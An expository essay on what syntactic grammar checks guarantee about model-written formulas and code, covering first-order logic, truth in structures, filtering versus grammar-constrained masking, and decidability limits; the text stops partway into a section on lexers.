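# Syntactic well-formedness checks on model-written code and proofs: what a grammar guarantees about a formula and what it leaves open

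## Formulas, meanings and the two ways to apply a grammar

A syntactic well-formedness check tests whether a piece of text in a formal language, such as a line of Python, a database query or a formula of logic, obeys that language's grammar. Compilers and proof-checking programs begin with such a check. It has become more important since people began to use language models to write code and mathematical proofs. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027) point out in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that a missing quotation mark or an extra comma may be enough for the receiving program to reject the whole output.

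Passing the check establishes very little about a formula's meaning. A grammatical formula can be false, true of some numbers and false of others, or impossible to make true. Logicians have exact terms for these differences, and a very small language is enough to show them.

### A grammar for first-order formulas

First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines first-order formulas with a short list of formation rules and a final clause that excludes everything else. The grammar below follows the same pattern. Its two predicates are L(y, x), read "y is less than x", and P(x), which stands for any property of x.

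```
F ::= A | ¬F | (F ∧ F) | (F ∨ F) | (F → F) | ∀V F | ∃V F
A ::= L(V, V) | P(V)
V ::= x | y | z | V′
```

Each line gives a symbol on the left and, separated by bars, the strings that may replace it. F stands for a formula, A for an atomic formula (one with no smaller formula inside it) and V for a variable. The connectives ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is". The prime in the last line makes the supply of variables unlimited (x, x′, x″ and so on). Every rule replaces one symbol regardless of what surrounds it, so this is a context-free grammar, the usual form for the syntax of programming languages.

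A well-formed formula is any string that these rules can produce from F. The formula for "for every x there is a y less than x" takes eight replacements:

```
F
∀V F
∀x F
∀x ∃V F
∀x ∃y F
∀x ∃y A
∀x ∃y L(V, V)
∀x ∃y L(y, V)
∀x ∃y L(y, x)
```

A parser works in the opposite direction. It takes a finished string, looks for a series of replacements that would produce it, and returns the result as a tree. If no such series exists, it reports an error. Five strings are the examples from here on.

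| String | In words | What a parser returns |
|---|---|---|
| ∃y L(y x) | (none) | an error at the x |
| ∃y L(y, x) | there is a y less than x | a tree: ∃y, and below it L(y, x) |
| ∀x ∃y L(y, x) | for every x there is a y less than x | a tree: ∀x, then ∃y, then L(y, x) |
| ∃x L(x, x) | there is an x less than itself | a tree: ∃x, and below it L(x, x) |
| ∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) | there is an x that has P and lacks P | a tree: ∃x, then ∧ with the branches P(x) and ¬P(x) |

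The parser rejects the first string at the x, because only a comma or a prime can follow `∃y L(y`. It accepts the other four without distinguishing among them.

Without parentheses, A ∧ B ∨ C would have two trees, one for "either A and B, or C" and one for "A, and either B or C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that in a language with parentheses every formula has exactly one tree, a result called "unique readability". The definition of truth depends on this result because a formula's truth is worked out by following its tree.

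In ∃y L(y, x), the quantifier ∃y binds the y inside L(y, x), but nothing binds the x. An occurrence of a variable is free if no quantifier binds it. A formula with a free variable is open, and one without any is a sentence, or closed formula. The grammar above produces both kinds, and no context-free grammar can produce exactly the sentences when the supply of variables is unlimited.

Working systems therefore deal with free variables outside the grammar. TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem provers (programs that search for proofs), publishes a detailed grammar for first-order formulas. The requirement "All variables must be quantified" appears only as a comment beside a rule, and the rules themselves allow free variables. The theorem prover Prover9 accepts free variables and treats them as universally quantified at the outermost level. A user who forgets the first quantifier and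 types ∃y L(y, x) has in effect entered ∀x ∃y L(y, x), and gets no error message. The user may have meant that, but the program cannot check.

### Truth in a structure

Symbols have no meaning on their own. A structure gives them meaning through a domain and an interpretation. The domain is a non-empty set of objects that the variables range over, and the interpretation specifies which objects or pairs of objects each predicate holds of. In the structure of the integers, the domain is …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … and L holds of every pair whose first member is smaller than its second. The structure of the natural numbers has the same reading of L, but its domain is 0, 1, 2, ….

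The modern definition of truth in a structure derives from Alfred Tarski's work. It uses a more general relation, satisfaction, between formulas and assignments, where an assignment gives every variable an object from the domain. An assignment satisfies L(y, x) if L holds of the objects it gives to y and x. It satisfies ¬F if it does not satisfy F, and (F ∧ G) if it satisfies both F and G; the other connectives are defined similarly. It satisfies ∀x F if every assignment that differs from it at most in the object given to x satisfies F, and ∃x F if at least one such assignment does.

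In the natural numbers, an assignment satisfies ∃y L(y, x) if it gives x the value 3, since 2 is less than 3, but not if it gives x the value 0. The formula is therefore a condition that some numbers meet, and is neither true nor false in that structure. Tarski's example of such a condition is "x is white", which snow satisfies.

The choice of assignment makes no difference to whether a sentence is satisfied. Tarski (1944) observed in *The Semantic Conception of Truth* that either all objects satisfy a sentence or none do, so it can be called true in the first case and false in the second. Truth has to be defined through satisfaction because the parts of a sentence are often not sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains, the truth of ∀x ∃y L(y, x) cannot depend on the truth of ∃y L(y, x), because ∃y L(y, x) has no truth value. Tarski's first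 definition, from 1933, covered languages whose sentences already had fixed meanings. The version now in use, in which a sentence can be true in one structure and false in another, goes back to a 1956 paper by Tarski and Robert Vaught.

Under this definition, ∀x ∃y L(y, x) is true in the integers, because x − 1 is always an integer less than x, and false in the natural numbers, because none is less than 0. The sentence ∃x L(x, x) is false in both, because no number is less than itself. It is still satisfiable, meaning that it is true in at least one structure. For example, it is true in the integers if L(x, y) means that x is at most y, because every integer is at most itself. The sentence ∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) is unsatisfiable, because P cannot both hold and not hold of the same object in any structure.

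A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure. The negation of an unsatisfiable sentence is valid, for example ¬∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)). For every sentence F that the grammar produces, it also produces ¬F, and exactly one of the two is true in any given structure. So knowing only that the grammar produced a sentence gives no reason to think the sentence is true.

Theorem provers report syntax errors separately from results about a formula's meaning. TPTP's *The SZS Presentation Standards*, which fix the wording of provers' output, use the status "InputError" for a formula the prover cannot read and "Unsatisfiable" for a verdict on one it has read and analysed. In TPTP's list of verdicts, "Theorem" requires that the conjecture be true in every structure in which the axioms are true.

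### Filtering and masking

A language model writes one token at a time. Tokens are short strings of characters, such as a word, part of a word or a cluster of punctuation marks, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, including a special symbol for stopping. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats until the stop symbol is drawn. No step uses a grammar. After ∃y L(y a capable model gives a comma a high probability but usually leaves some for x, which would be a syntax error. If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, a text of a thousand tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one.

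One way to apply a grammar is as a filter. The model writes freely, a parser checks the finished output, and the system discards whatever fails and tries again. This is called rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted outputs follow the model's own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the constraint, but that there is no guarantee on how many attempts it will take. If one output in fifty parses, it takes fifty attempts on average to get one that does.

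The other use is to mask tokens during generation. Before the model samples each token, a checker finds which tokens could still lead to a string the grammar accepts, sets the probability of the others to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. This is called grammar-constrained decoding. A viable prefix is a partial output that at least one continuation turns into an acceptable complete output. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) permits a token v after the text w if some string u makes wvu a member of the language. A checker is sound if every token it allows keeps the prefix viable, and complete if it allows every token that does. Doing this quickly for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens takes considerable engineering.

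With a mask in place, the model can never produce the string ∃y L(y x), because ∃y L(y is a viable prefix and ∃y L(y x is not. The mask still allows ∃y L(y, x). No formula in this grammar is the beginning of a longer one, so the mask then forces the model to stop, leaving x free.

Filtering and masking both exclude every ungrammatical string, but they do not give the remaining strings the same probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has a small example. Suppose a model writes strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally likely, and a grammar accepts only 00000 and the strings that start with 1. Filtering gives each of the 17 accepted strings a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. Each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32.

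The general rule follows from the rescaling. Let P(s) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the string s, and let mᵢ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i. Then

```
filtering:  P(s) / Z                    Z = total probability of all grammatical strings
masking:    P(s) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ)
```

Z is the same for every string, so filtering preserves the ratios between their probabilities. The product in the second line differs from string to string, and *AdapTrack* (2025) uses the ratio of two such products to show how masking distorts the model's preferences. For 00000 the product is 1 · ½ · ½ · ½ · ½ = 1/16, so masking raises the string's probability from 1/32 to 1/2.

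*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes an exact correction, though it is rarely practical. Each token is weighted by the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from that token, will produce a grammatical text. In the example that probability is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, so the two digits should come up in the ratio 1 to 16, which restores the probability of 1/17 for an initial 0. For a real grammar the calculation would have to cover all possible continuations, which nobody can do exactly.

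### Checks in order of strictness

Parsing is the weakest of five possible checks on a formula or program. The next, scope checking, tests whether every variable is bound by a quantifier or declaration. It rejects ∃y L(y, x) and accepts the three sentences.

Type checking tests whether each part is used as its declared kind permits. The small grammar has only one kind of object, so a type checker would find no errors in its formulas. If the grammar also had variables for people, and L applied only to numbers, then "For every person x there is a number y with L(y, x)" would parse and have no free variables, but a type checker would reject it.

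Testing checks behaviour one case at a time. A programmer runs the code on chosen inputs, and a logician can check a sentence at chosen values. Someone who tests ∀x ∃y L(y, x) in the natural numbers with x = 1, 2, … up to a million will find a smaller y every time, but the sentence is false because no natural number is smaller than 0. A failed test can refute a general claim, but no finite number of passed tests can establish a claim about infinitely many cases.

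Proof checking covers all the cases at once. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs for a computer to verify. According to the reference manual for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, Lean first parses the text, then translates it into a much simpler core language, a stage that includes type checking, and finally passes the result to the kernel, a small trusted program that accepts or rejects it. Lean will accept ∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) as a statement even though it can't be true, but the kernel should reject any supposed proof of it.

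The checks are ranked by how much a pass establishes, but they do not nest perfectly. A Python program can pass all its tests and fail a type checker, and Lean's kernel is itself a type checker, for a language in which each statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type. None of the five checks compares the formula with what its author meant. The formulas ∃y ∀x L(y, x), "there is a y less than every x", and ∀x ∃y L(y, x), "for every x there is a y less than it", both parse, have no free variables and type-check, but they make different claims.

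### Three views on using grammars with language models

Some researchers favour enforcing the grammar during generation because they consider guaranteed parseable output useful even when it contains other errors. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports 100 per cent syntactic correctness on two formal languages in every configuration of its decoder, though task accuracy varied with the search method.

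Others would let the model write freely and check its output afterwards, because a mask can push the model away from its better answers and a compiler or proof checker will catch malformed output anyway. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and retrains the model to suit it, but acknowledges that grammar constraints can substantially degrade content quality when they poorly match the model's preferred outputs.

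Other papers propose adding types, scope and other parts of the meaning to the constraint, since a context-free grammar leaves them out. *AGDecode* (2026) does this, and describes semantic constraints as much more complex and time-consuming than syntactic ones.

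## What each kind of grammar can guarantee about a formula

The form of a grammar's rules determines which languages it can generate. Noam Chomsky's hierarchy distinguishes four kinds of grammar, and Ganea (2013), in *On the Grammar of First-Order Logic*, uses it to classify the language of first-order logic. In a regular grammar, the most restricted kind, each rule adds at most one symbol and specifies which group of rules applies next, so the string grows from left to right. A context-free rule replaces a single symbol with any string. A context-sensitive rule may replace several neighbouring symbols together but never shortens the string. An unrestricted rule may also shorten it. Each kind of grammar can generate every language that the more restricted kinds can, and others.

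A grammar can guarantee a property by generating very little. For example, a grammar whose only output is ∀x (P(x) → P(x)) guarantees valid outputs. The useful question is whether a grammar can generate exactly the strings that have a given property.

### Formulas and sentences

Regular grammars are too weak even for formulas. A formula can open any number of parentheses before it closes the first, but in a regular grammar only the symbol to be rewritten next can record how many are open. There are finitely many such symbols, so the grammar cannot keep track of arbitrarily many open parentheses. A context-free rule such as F ::= (F ∧ F) adds both parentheses in one step, so they always match. The formulas of the small grammar with L and P therefore form a context-free language.

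Whether a context-free grammar can guarantee that each predicate has the right number of terms depends on the notation. Ganea considers a language with an unlimited supply of predicates, each marked with its number of places. The formulas are context-free if that number is written as a row of strokes, one per place, but not if it is written in binary. A binary numeral made of m ones must be followed by 2ᵐ − 1 terms. Repeating part of the numeral at least doubles the number of terms required, but the corresponding repetition among the terms less than doubles the number present, so the result has too few terms. Ganea shows that even a finite set of context-free grammars, imposed together, cannot generate exactly these formulas. A program can still check them using memory that grows only as the logarithm of the formula's length.

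The sentences are not context-free even in the simple notation. The primes after a variable are a kind of number, and the proof uses strings of this form:

```
∀x′…′ L(x′…′, x′…′)      with i, j and k primes
```

The string is a sentence exactly when i = j = k, because otherwise the quantifier leaves at least one later variable free.

The proof uses two standard facts about context-free languages. One is that the intersection of a context-free language and a regular language is also context-free. The pattern above, with any i, j and k, is regular. So if the set of sentences were context-free, the set of strings of this pattern with i = j = k would be too.

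The other fact is the pumping lemma. For every context-free language there is a number p such that any string in the language with p or more symbols divides into five parts, q r s t u, where r s t has at most p symbols, r and t are not both empty, and repeating r and t the same number of times keeps the string in the language. The lemma holds because a long string has a deep parse tree. On a deep branch some grammar symbol must occur below itself, and the piece of tree between its two occurrences can occur any number of times.

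Let i = j = k = p. The stretch r s t is too short to reach from the first block of primes to the last, because the middle block has p primes. Suppose we double r and t. If either contains something other than primes, the result has an extra ∀, L, x or punctuation mark and no longer fits the pattern. If they contain only primes, one or two blocks grow and at least one does not. In both cases the new string is not in the language, which contradicts the lemma. So no context-free grammar generates exactly the sentences.

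Harold Levin conjectured this result, and Bill Marsh and Barbara Partee published it in the 1980s. Ganea, who proves it using a stronger relative of the pumping lemma, notes that several people found proofs independently.

### A fixed stock of variable names

The proof relies on an unlimited supply of variable names. If a language has only k variable names, a context-free grammar can generate exactly its sentences. The grammar has one copy of the symbol F for each set S of names that the enclosing quantifiers have bound.

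```
F[S] ::= A[S] | ¬F[S] | (F[S] ∧ F[S]) | (F[S] ∨ F[S]) | (F[S] → F[S])
F[S] ::= ∀v F[S ∪ {v}] | ∃v F[S ∪ {v}]      for each of the k names v
A[S] ::= L(u, v) | P(u)                     for all names u and v in S
```

The starting symbol is F[∅]. The derivation of ∀x ∃y L(y, x) goes through F[{x}] and then F[{x, y}], which permits atomic formulas containing both x and y. A derivation that begins with ∃y reaches F[{y}], where the only atomic formulas are L(y, y) and P(y), so ∃y L(y, x) has no derivation. Induction on formula length shows that F[S] generates exactly the formulas whose free variables all belong to S, so F[∅] generates exactly the sentences.

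A mask built from this grammar would block ∃y L(y, x), because it allows only y as the last argument.

The grammar needs one copy of F for each subset of the names, so k names need 2ᵏ copies. Three names need 8, ten need 1,024 and twenty need 1,048,576. A program can avoid writing out the copies by computing the set of bound names as it reads the text, which is how attribute grammars and type systems work.

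Limiting sentences to a fixed number of names also limits what they can express, even though a sentence can reuse a name. Suppose one structure has three objects and another has four, and L holds between every two different objects in each. A sentence with three names can refer to at most three objects at a time. Whenever it introduces an object different from the other two, both structures have one available, so every three-name sentence has the same truth value in both. But "there are four objects, every two of which stand in the relation L" is true only in the larger structure, so no three-name sentence can express it.

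### Indexed grammars and unlimited names

To handle unlimited names, a grammar's symbols need to carry an unlimited amount of information. In 1968 Alfred Aho introduced indexed grammars, in which each replaceable symbol carries a stack, a list that changes only at its top. A rule can add a mark to the stack or remove the top mark. When a rule replaces a symbol with several others, each gets a copy of the whole stack.

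A context-free grammar cannot do this copying. The following indexed grammar generates exactly the sentences whose variables are x, x′, x″ and so on. The stack is written with its top on the left, and σ stands for the rest of the stack.

```
F[σ]  ::= A[σ] | ¬F[σ] | (F[σ] ∧ F[σ]) | (F[σ] ∨ F[σ]) | (F[σ] → F[σ]) | N[#σ]
N[σ]  ::= N[1σ] | ∀W[σ] F[σ] | ∃W[σ] F[σ]
W[1σ] ::= W[σ]′
W[#σ] ::= x
A[σ]  ::= L(C[σ], C[σ]) | P(C[σ])
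C[σ]  ::= W[σ] | D[σ]
D[1σ] ::= D[σ]
D[#σ] ::= C[σ]
```

The symbol N generates a new variable name and stores it on the stack as a row of 1s, one for each prime mark, followed by #. W writes the top name on the stack into the formula. Wherever an atomic formula has a variable, C either uses W to write the top name or uses D to discard it and moves to the next.

In the derivation of ∀x′ ∃x L(x, x′), the stack is 1# after the first quantifier and #1# after the second. The first C in L(C, C) writes the top name, x. The second discards x and writes x′. If C discards every name, the stack is empty, no rule applies, and the derivation cannot finish. So a variable can occur only inside the scope of a quantifier that binds it.

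Indexed grammars may be unable to enforce a closely related property, that every quantifier binds at least one occurrence of its variable. In ∀x ∃y P(x), the quantifier ∃y binds nothing. Such a quantifier is called vacuous, and in practice it often points to a slip. *Re Logic and Linguistics* (Marsh, 2007) recalls that Marsh and Partee conjectured in 1984 that no indexed grammar generates exactly the formulas without vacuous quantifiers. Each quantifier's variable must be used somewhere below it, so at every "and" or "or" the grammar must decide which half of the formula will use which variables. This is difficult because an indexed grammar's stack can only be copied whole or shortened from the top.

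*No Vacuous Quantification Constraints in Syntax* (Potts, 2002) reviews Marsh and Partee's proof that no context-free grammar generates exactly the formulas without vacuous quantifiers, and adds an argument for their conjecture that no indexed grammar does either. A program can always tell whether an indexed grammar generates any string. Potts extends a logic for describing trees with a device that links each variable to its quantifier, without limit on the number of links, and shows that the same question is undecidable in the extended logic. Potts stresses that this does not prove the conjecture, because a grammar might exclude vacuous quantifiers without such a device. Marsh wrote in 2007 that the conjecture was still open as far as he knew, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared since.

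### Declarations in programming languages

Many programming languages require a program to declare each variable before using it, which raises the same problem as binding. ALGOL 60 was an early language whose official definition combined a context-free grammar with restrictions in ordinary prose. Floyd (1962), in *On the nonexistence of a phrase structure grammar for ALGOL 60*, proved that no grammar of this type could define the whole language. Okhotin, in *Describing the syntax of programming languages using conjunctive and Boolean grammars*, translates Floyd's example into the language C:

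```
main() { int x…x; x…x = x…x; }      with i, j and k letters x
```

As in the three-number problem, the program is correct only if i = j = k, since otherwise the assignment uses an undeclared variable.

Brown (1963), in *Note on the proof of the non-existence of a phrase structure grammar*, found a gap in the original proof. Floyd had assumed that every ALGOL program is a block, a unit that can contain declarations, but on the usual reading of the definition some programs are not blocks. The theorem still holds, because the proof can consider only the strings that fit one regular pattern, as the argument for sentences does. If the pattern admits only blocks with one declaration and one assignment, the other programs in the language don't affect the proof.

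Indexed grammars are enough for the sentences of first-order logic but not for C, as an example from Okhotin shows. Suppose a program declares f with i arguments and then calls it with k arguments, each of which is itself a call of f. The program is correct only if i = k and every inner call also has i arguments. No indexed grammar can generate exactly the correct programs of this form.

A rule in a conjunctive grammar can require a string to fit two patterns at once. To check that three numbers are equal, one pattern requires only i = j and the other requires only j = k. Variable names use many different letters, and no finite set of context-free patterns, imposed together on the whole string, can check that two such names are the same. A conjunctive grammar can make this check because it can require both patterns inside a rule that applies repeatedly. Boolean grammars also allow a rule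 to exclude a pattern.

Okhotin wrote a complete Boolean grammar for a small programming language with one data type, covering declaration before use, duplicate declarations and the number of arguments in each call. One parser for it takes time proportional to the fourth power of the program's length in the worst case. A reworked version without negation takes time proportional to the square. *Linear-space recognition for grammars with contexts* (2018) concerns another extension that can express declaration before use and has a parser that takes time proportional to the cube.

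### Propositional tautologies

Whether a variable is free depends only on a formula's form, but some grammars can also guarantee properties of meaning. The simplest case is propositional logic, which has no quantifiers and whose formulas use letters p, p′, p″ and so on to stand for whole statements. A tautology is a formula that is true whichever of its letters are true, such as (p ∨ ¬p).

With a fixed number of letters, a context-free grammar can generate exactly the tautologies. The construction resembles the one for a fixed stock of variables, but here each copy of F stands for a truth table, the list of truth values that a formula takes as its letters vary. With the single letter p there are four tables: always true, always false, the same as p and the opposite of p. Call the corresponding symbols T, N, P and Q. Some of the rules are

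```
T ::= (P ∨ Q) | (P → P) | (T ∧ T) | ¬N | …
N ::= (P ∧ Q) | (N ∨ N) | ¬T | …
P ::= p | ¬Q | (P ∧ T) | …
Q ::= ¬P | (Q ∨ N) | …
```

Starting from T gives exactly the tautologies, and allowing T, P or Q as the start gives exactly the satisfiable formulas. In this case, an ordinary grammar can guarantee a property that depends on truth values. But it needs one symbol for each truth table, and k letters have 2ᵏ combinations of truth values and so 2 to the power 2ᵏ tables. Three letters need 256 symbols, and five need more than four billion.

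With unlimited letters, the set of tautologies is no longer context-free. The formula (p → (p ∧ p)), with i, j and k primes after its three letters, is a tautology if i = j = k. Otherwise, at least one letter on the right differs from the letter on the left, and the formula is false when the left letter is true and that letter is false. The pumping argument then applies as before.

A context-sensitive grammar can generate exactly the propositional tautologies. Context-sensitive grammars generate the languages that a nondeterministic machine, one allowed to guess, can recognise using memory proportional to the length of the string (linear space). A machine can recognise tautologies within this limit without guessing, by evaluating the formula on one row of the truth table at a time and overwriting each row with the next.

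Checking a formula's truth table can take a very long time, because the table for 50 different letters has about 10¹⁵ rows. No known method is fast for all formulas. A context-sensitive grammar for the tautologies exists, but a parser for it could not be expected to run faster than existing tautology tests.

### Valid, satisfiable and true sentences

When formulas contain quantifiers, no finite table covers the possible cases, because a structure can have infinitely many objects. What remains possible depends on the difference between listing a set and deciding it. A program lists a set if it prints only members and eventually prints each one, though it may never stop. It decides a set if it always stops with a correct yes or no on whether a given item is a member. Unrestricted grammars generate exactly the sets that some program can list, because a program can try all derivations in turn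 and a grammar's rules can reproduce each step of a computation.

| Sentences of first-order logic | Can some grammar generate exactly these? | Can some program decide them? |
|---|---|---|
| valid (true in every structure) | yes, an unrestricted one | no |
| satisfiable (true in at least one structure) | no | no |
| true in at least one finite structure | yes, an unrestricted one | no |
| true in every finite structure | no | no |
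| true of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication | no | no |

The entry for valid sentences combines two theorems. The positive half comes from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that every valid sentence has a finite proof from a fixed set of logical rules. A program can therefore go through all finite strings in order of length, check whether each is a correct proof, and if so, print the sentence it proves. Every valid sentence eventually appears in the output.

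But someone waiting for a particular sentence to appear does not know whether it ever will. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that always gives an answer, a problem known as the Entscheidungsproblem ("decision problem"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing framed it as whether a machine could decide, for any given formula, if it is provable. Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, and Turing independently showed that no such procedure exists.

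The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* notes that Church's proof differs significantly from those in present-day textbooks. A common textbook proof constructs, for any machine M, a sentence of the form "if M starts on an empty tape and follows its rules, then M halts", with predicates for the machine's position and its tape contents at each time. The sentence is valid if and only if M does halt. A program that decided validity would therefore also decide which machines halt, and no program can do that.

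No context-sensitive grammar generates exactly the valid sentences either, because a program could then decide validity. The rules of such a grammar never shorten a string, so no string in the derivation of a sentence is longer than the sentence itself. There are finitely many strings of that length or less, and the program could search them all.

The result also limits masking. A sound and complete checker allows the model to stop after a text exactly when the text belongs to the language, so it decides membership. No such checker can exist for valid sentences, even though a grammar for them exists.

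No grammar generates exactly the satisfiable sentences. If one did, one could decide whether any sentence G is valid by listing the valid sentences and the satisfiable sentences side by side. Since ¬G is satisfiable exactly when G is not valid, either G would appear in the first list or ¬G in the second, which contradicts the undecidability of validity.

Finite structures reverse the pattern. A program can list the sentences that are true in at least one finite structure by trying all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide whether a given sentence is on that list. His theorem can also be proved by describing a machine's run with a sentence, this time one that is true in some finite structure exactly when the run ends. So, by the argument of the two listings, no grammar generates exactly the sentences true in every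 finite structure. One two-place predicate, such as L, is enough for all these negative results.

The difference between finite and infinite structures already appears with L. Take the sentence

```
(∀x ¬L(x, x) ∧ (∀x ∀y ∀z ((L(x, y) ∧ L(y, z)) → L(x, z)) ∧ ∀x ∃y L(y, x)))
```

The sentence is true in the integers with L read as "less than", but false in every finite structure. If we keep moving from each object to one below it, we eventually return to an object we have already visited. The middle clause then makes that object less than itself, which contradicts the first clause. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure but not valid. A tool that checks formulas only on small finite structures would find no counterexample to the negation, however long it ran.

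The last row of the table concerns a single structure, the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. If a grammar generated the true sentences, a program could decide whether any sentence F is true by generating them until F or ¬F appeared, since exactly one of the two is true. But sentences about addition and multiplication can encode the runs of machines, so the program could again decide which machines halt, which is impossible. The argument needs multiplication, because a program can decide which sentences about addition alone are true.

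Tarski proved the stronger result that, once formulas have code numbers, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. With such a formula, one could build a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. Every set of formulas that a grammar generates does have a formula true of exactly its members' code numbers, and so do some sets that no grammar generates. The set of true sentences is therefore well beyond what a grammar can generate.

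### Languages in which every sentence is satisfiable

A context-free grammar can still generate only satisfiable sentences if it is allowed to leave some satisfiable ones out. The simplest way is to remove negation from the small grammar and keep ∧, ∨, → and the quantifiers. Every sentence of the reduced language is then true in a structure with a single object, where P holds of the object and L holds between the object and itself. Every atomic formula is true in this structure, and joining true formulas with ∧, ∨ or →, or putting a quantifier in front of one, gives another true formula.

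The reduced language cannot express any sentence that is false in the one-object structure. That rules out contradictions, but it also rules out ∀x ¬L(x, x), "nothing is less than itself", so the language cannot describe an ordinary ordering of numbers.

The only sentences lost are those that are false in the one-object structure, because every other sentence is equivalent to one without negation. Let E be the sentence (∀x P(x) ∧ ∀x ∀y L(x, y)). Replacing each part of the form ¬G with (G → E) gives the equivalent sentence. If either predicate fails somewhere in a structure, E is false there, so (G → E) means the same as ¬G. If both predicates hold of everything, the original sentence and its replacement are both true.

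Definite clauses are narrower but widely used, for example as the basis of the programming language Prolog. A definite clause has the form "if A₁ and … and Aₙ, then B", with one atomic conclusion and possibly no conditions. Any set of definite clauses is satisfiable, since all of them are true when every atomic formula is true. Definite clauses cannot express an alternative such as "p or q". If two assignments of truth values satisfy a set of definite clauses, then so does the combined assignment that makes true only the letters true in both. When the conditions of a clause hold in the combined assignment, they hold in both original ones, so the conclusion holds in both and therefore in the combined assignment. The formula "p or q" lacks this property, because it is true when only p is true and when only q is true, but false when neither is.

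A set of definite clauses is never contradictory, but with function symbols the clauses can describe any computation, so no program can decide in general whether a given conclusion follows from them.

In first-order logic, any grammar that generates only satisfiable sentences leaves some satisfiable claim inexpressible. Two sentences F and G are equivalent exactly when ((F → G) ∧ (G → F)) is valid, and a program can list the valid sentences. A program can therefore also list every sentence equivalent to one of the grammar's outputs. All of these are satisfiable, but no program can list all the satisfiable sentences, so at least one satisfiable sentence is not equivalent to any of the grammar's outputs. Purdy (2006) makes a similar point about restricted parts of first-order logic in which a program can decide validity, where the restriction reduces what the formulas can express.

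### Languages in which every program halts

Restrictions on form can also guarantee that programs halt. Suppose the only loop in a programming language has the form "repeat n times", where the value of n is fixed before the loop begins. Every program then halts on every input, because a loop whose body always halts also halts, even when loops are nested. A context-free grammar can enforce the form of the loop, but the guarantee also depends on the rule that fixes n.

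No language of this kind can compute every function that a program could compute with a definite result for each input. The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose a program can list the programs of the language as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and that each one halts on every natural number and returns a natural number. Define a function g by

```
g(n) = pₙ(n) + 1
```

A general-purpose program can compute g. Given n, it runs the listing as far as pₙ, runs pₙ on n, and adds 1 to the result. This always finishes because pₙ always halts. But g differs from every pₙ at input n, so no program in the language computes g.

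The argument applies to every grammar whose programs all halt, so no grammar generates exactly the Python programs that halt on every number and return a number. If one did, it would generate the program for g, and g would have to differ from itself.

The language also can't contain an interpreter for itself, at least if it can add 1 and use the same input twice. An interpreter would take n and m and return pₙ(m), so a program could run it on n and n and add 1 to compute g.

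A grammar that allows only bounded loops rules out some computable functions, but in practice it matters more that it rules out some ways of writing programs. If bounded loops can compute a bound on a program's running time, then a program with only bounded loops can get the same result by simulating the original for that many steps. These bounds include numbers far larger than any computer could count to. But the programmer has to supply the bound, and often has none for a search that stops when it finds something. The guarantee of halting is also weak for the user, because it covers a loop that repeats 10³⁰ times and would take too long to finish.

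## The case for enforcing a grammar while the model writes

A program can decide whether a text belongs to a context-free language. It can also decide whether a partial text can still be completed into one that does, because these partial texts themselves form a context-free language. The case for masking is that one can therefore prove, before the model writes anything, that whatever it finishes will parse. No mask can confine a model to exactly the valid sentences, because no program can decide validity.

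### The algorithm and its proof

Let L be the language of the grammar. The decoder starts with an empty text w and repeats these steps:

```
1. Allow each token v for which wv is a viable prefix.
2. Allow the stop symbol if w is in L.
3. Mask every other symbol.
4. Draw a symbol. If it is the stop symbol, return w. Otherwise append it to w.
```

The proof is by induction and assumes that L contains at least one string and that every character is also a token. The claim is that w is a viable prefix at the start of every round. This is true in the first round, because the empty text can grow into any string of L. If it is true in some round and the decoder then appends v, step 1 must have allowed v, so wv, the text at the start of the next round, is a viable prefix.

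The decoder therefore never gets stuck. Since w is viable, wu is in L for some string u. If u is empty, w is in L and step 2 allows the model to stop. If u is not empty, step 1 allows its first character, because the rest of u still completes the text. The decoder returns w only after drawing the stop symbol, which step 2 allows only when w is in L, so every finished output is in L.

A decoder that checked only the stop symbol would also never return an ungrammatical text. But it could let the model write ∃y L(y x, which no continuation can turn into a formula, and the model could then never stop. Step 1 prevents this by allowing only tokens that keep the text viable. It also allows every such token, so the model can still write any string of L. Each beginning of the string is viable, however the string divides into tokens.

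The proof does not refer to the language model, so the guarantee holds for any model, prompt and sequence of random draws. By contrast, hardly anyone can prove anything about a neural network's output by examining its parameters. Filtering cannot guarantee even one grammatical output within a fixed number of attempts.

Masking also helps in practice, especially with small models. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that masking improved Llama-3B's correctness on every task, and presents it as an alternative to using a larger model.

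### Tokens and terminals

Step 1 is hard to carry out quickly. Parsing a programming language usually takes two stages. A lexer groups the characters into terminals, such as numbers, names, keywords and brackets, and a parser checks the sequence of terminals against the grammar. To decide where a terminal ends, the lexer normally takes the longest match, so it reads 12 as one number, not as a 1 followed by a 2.

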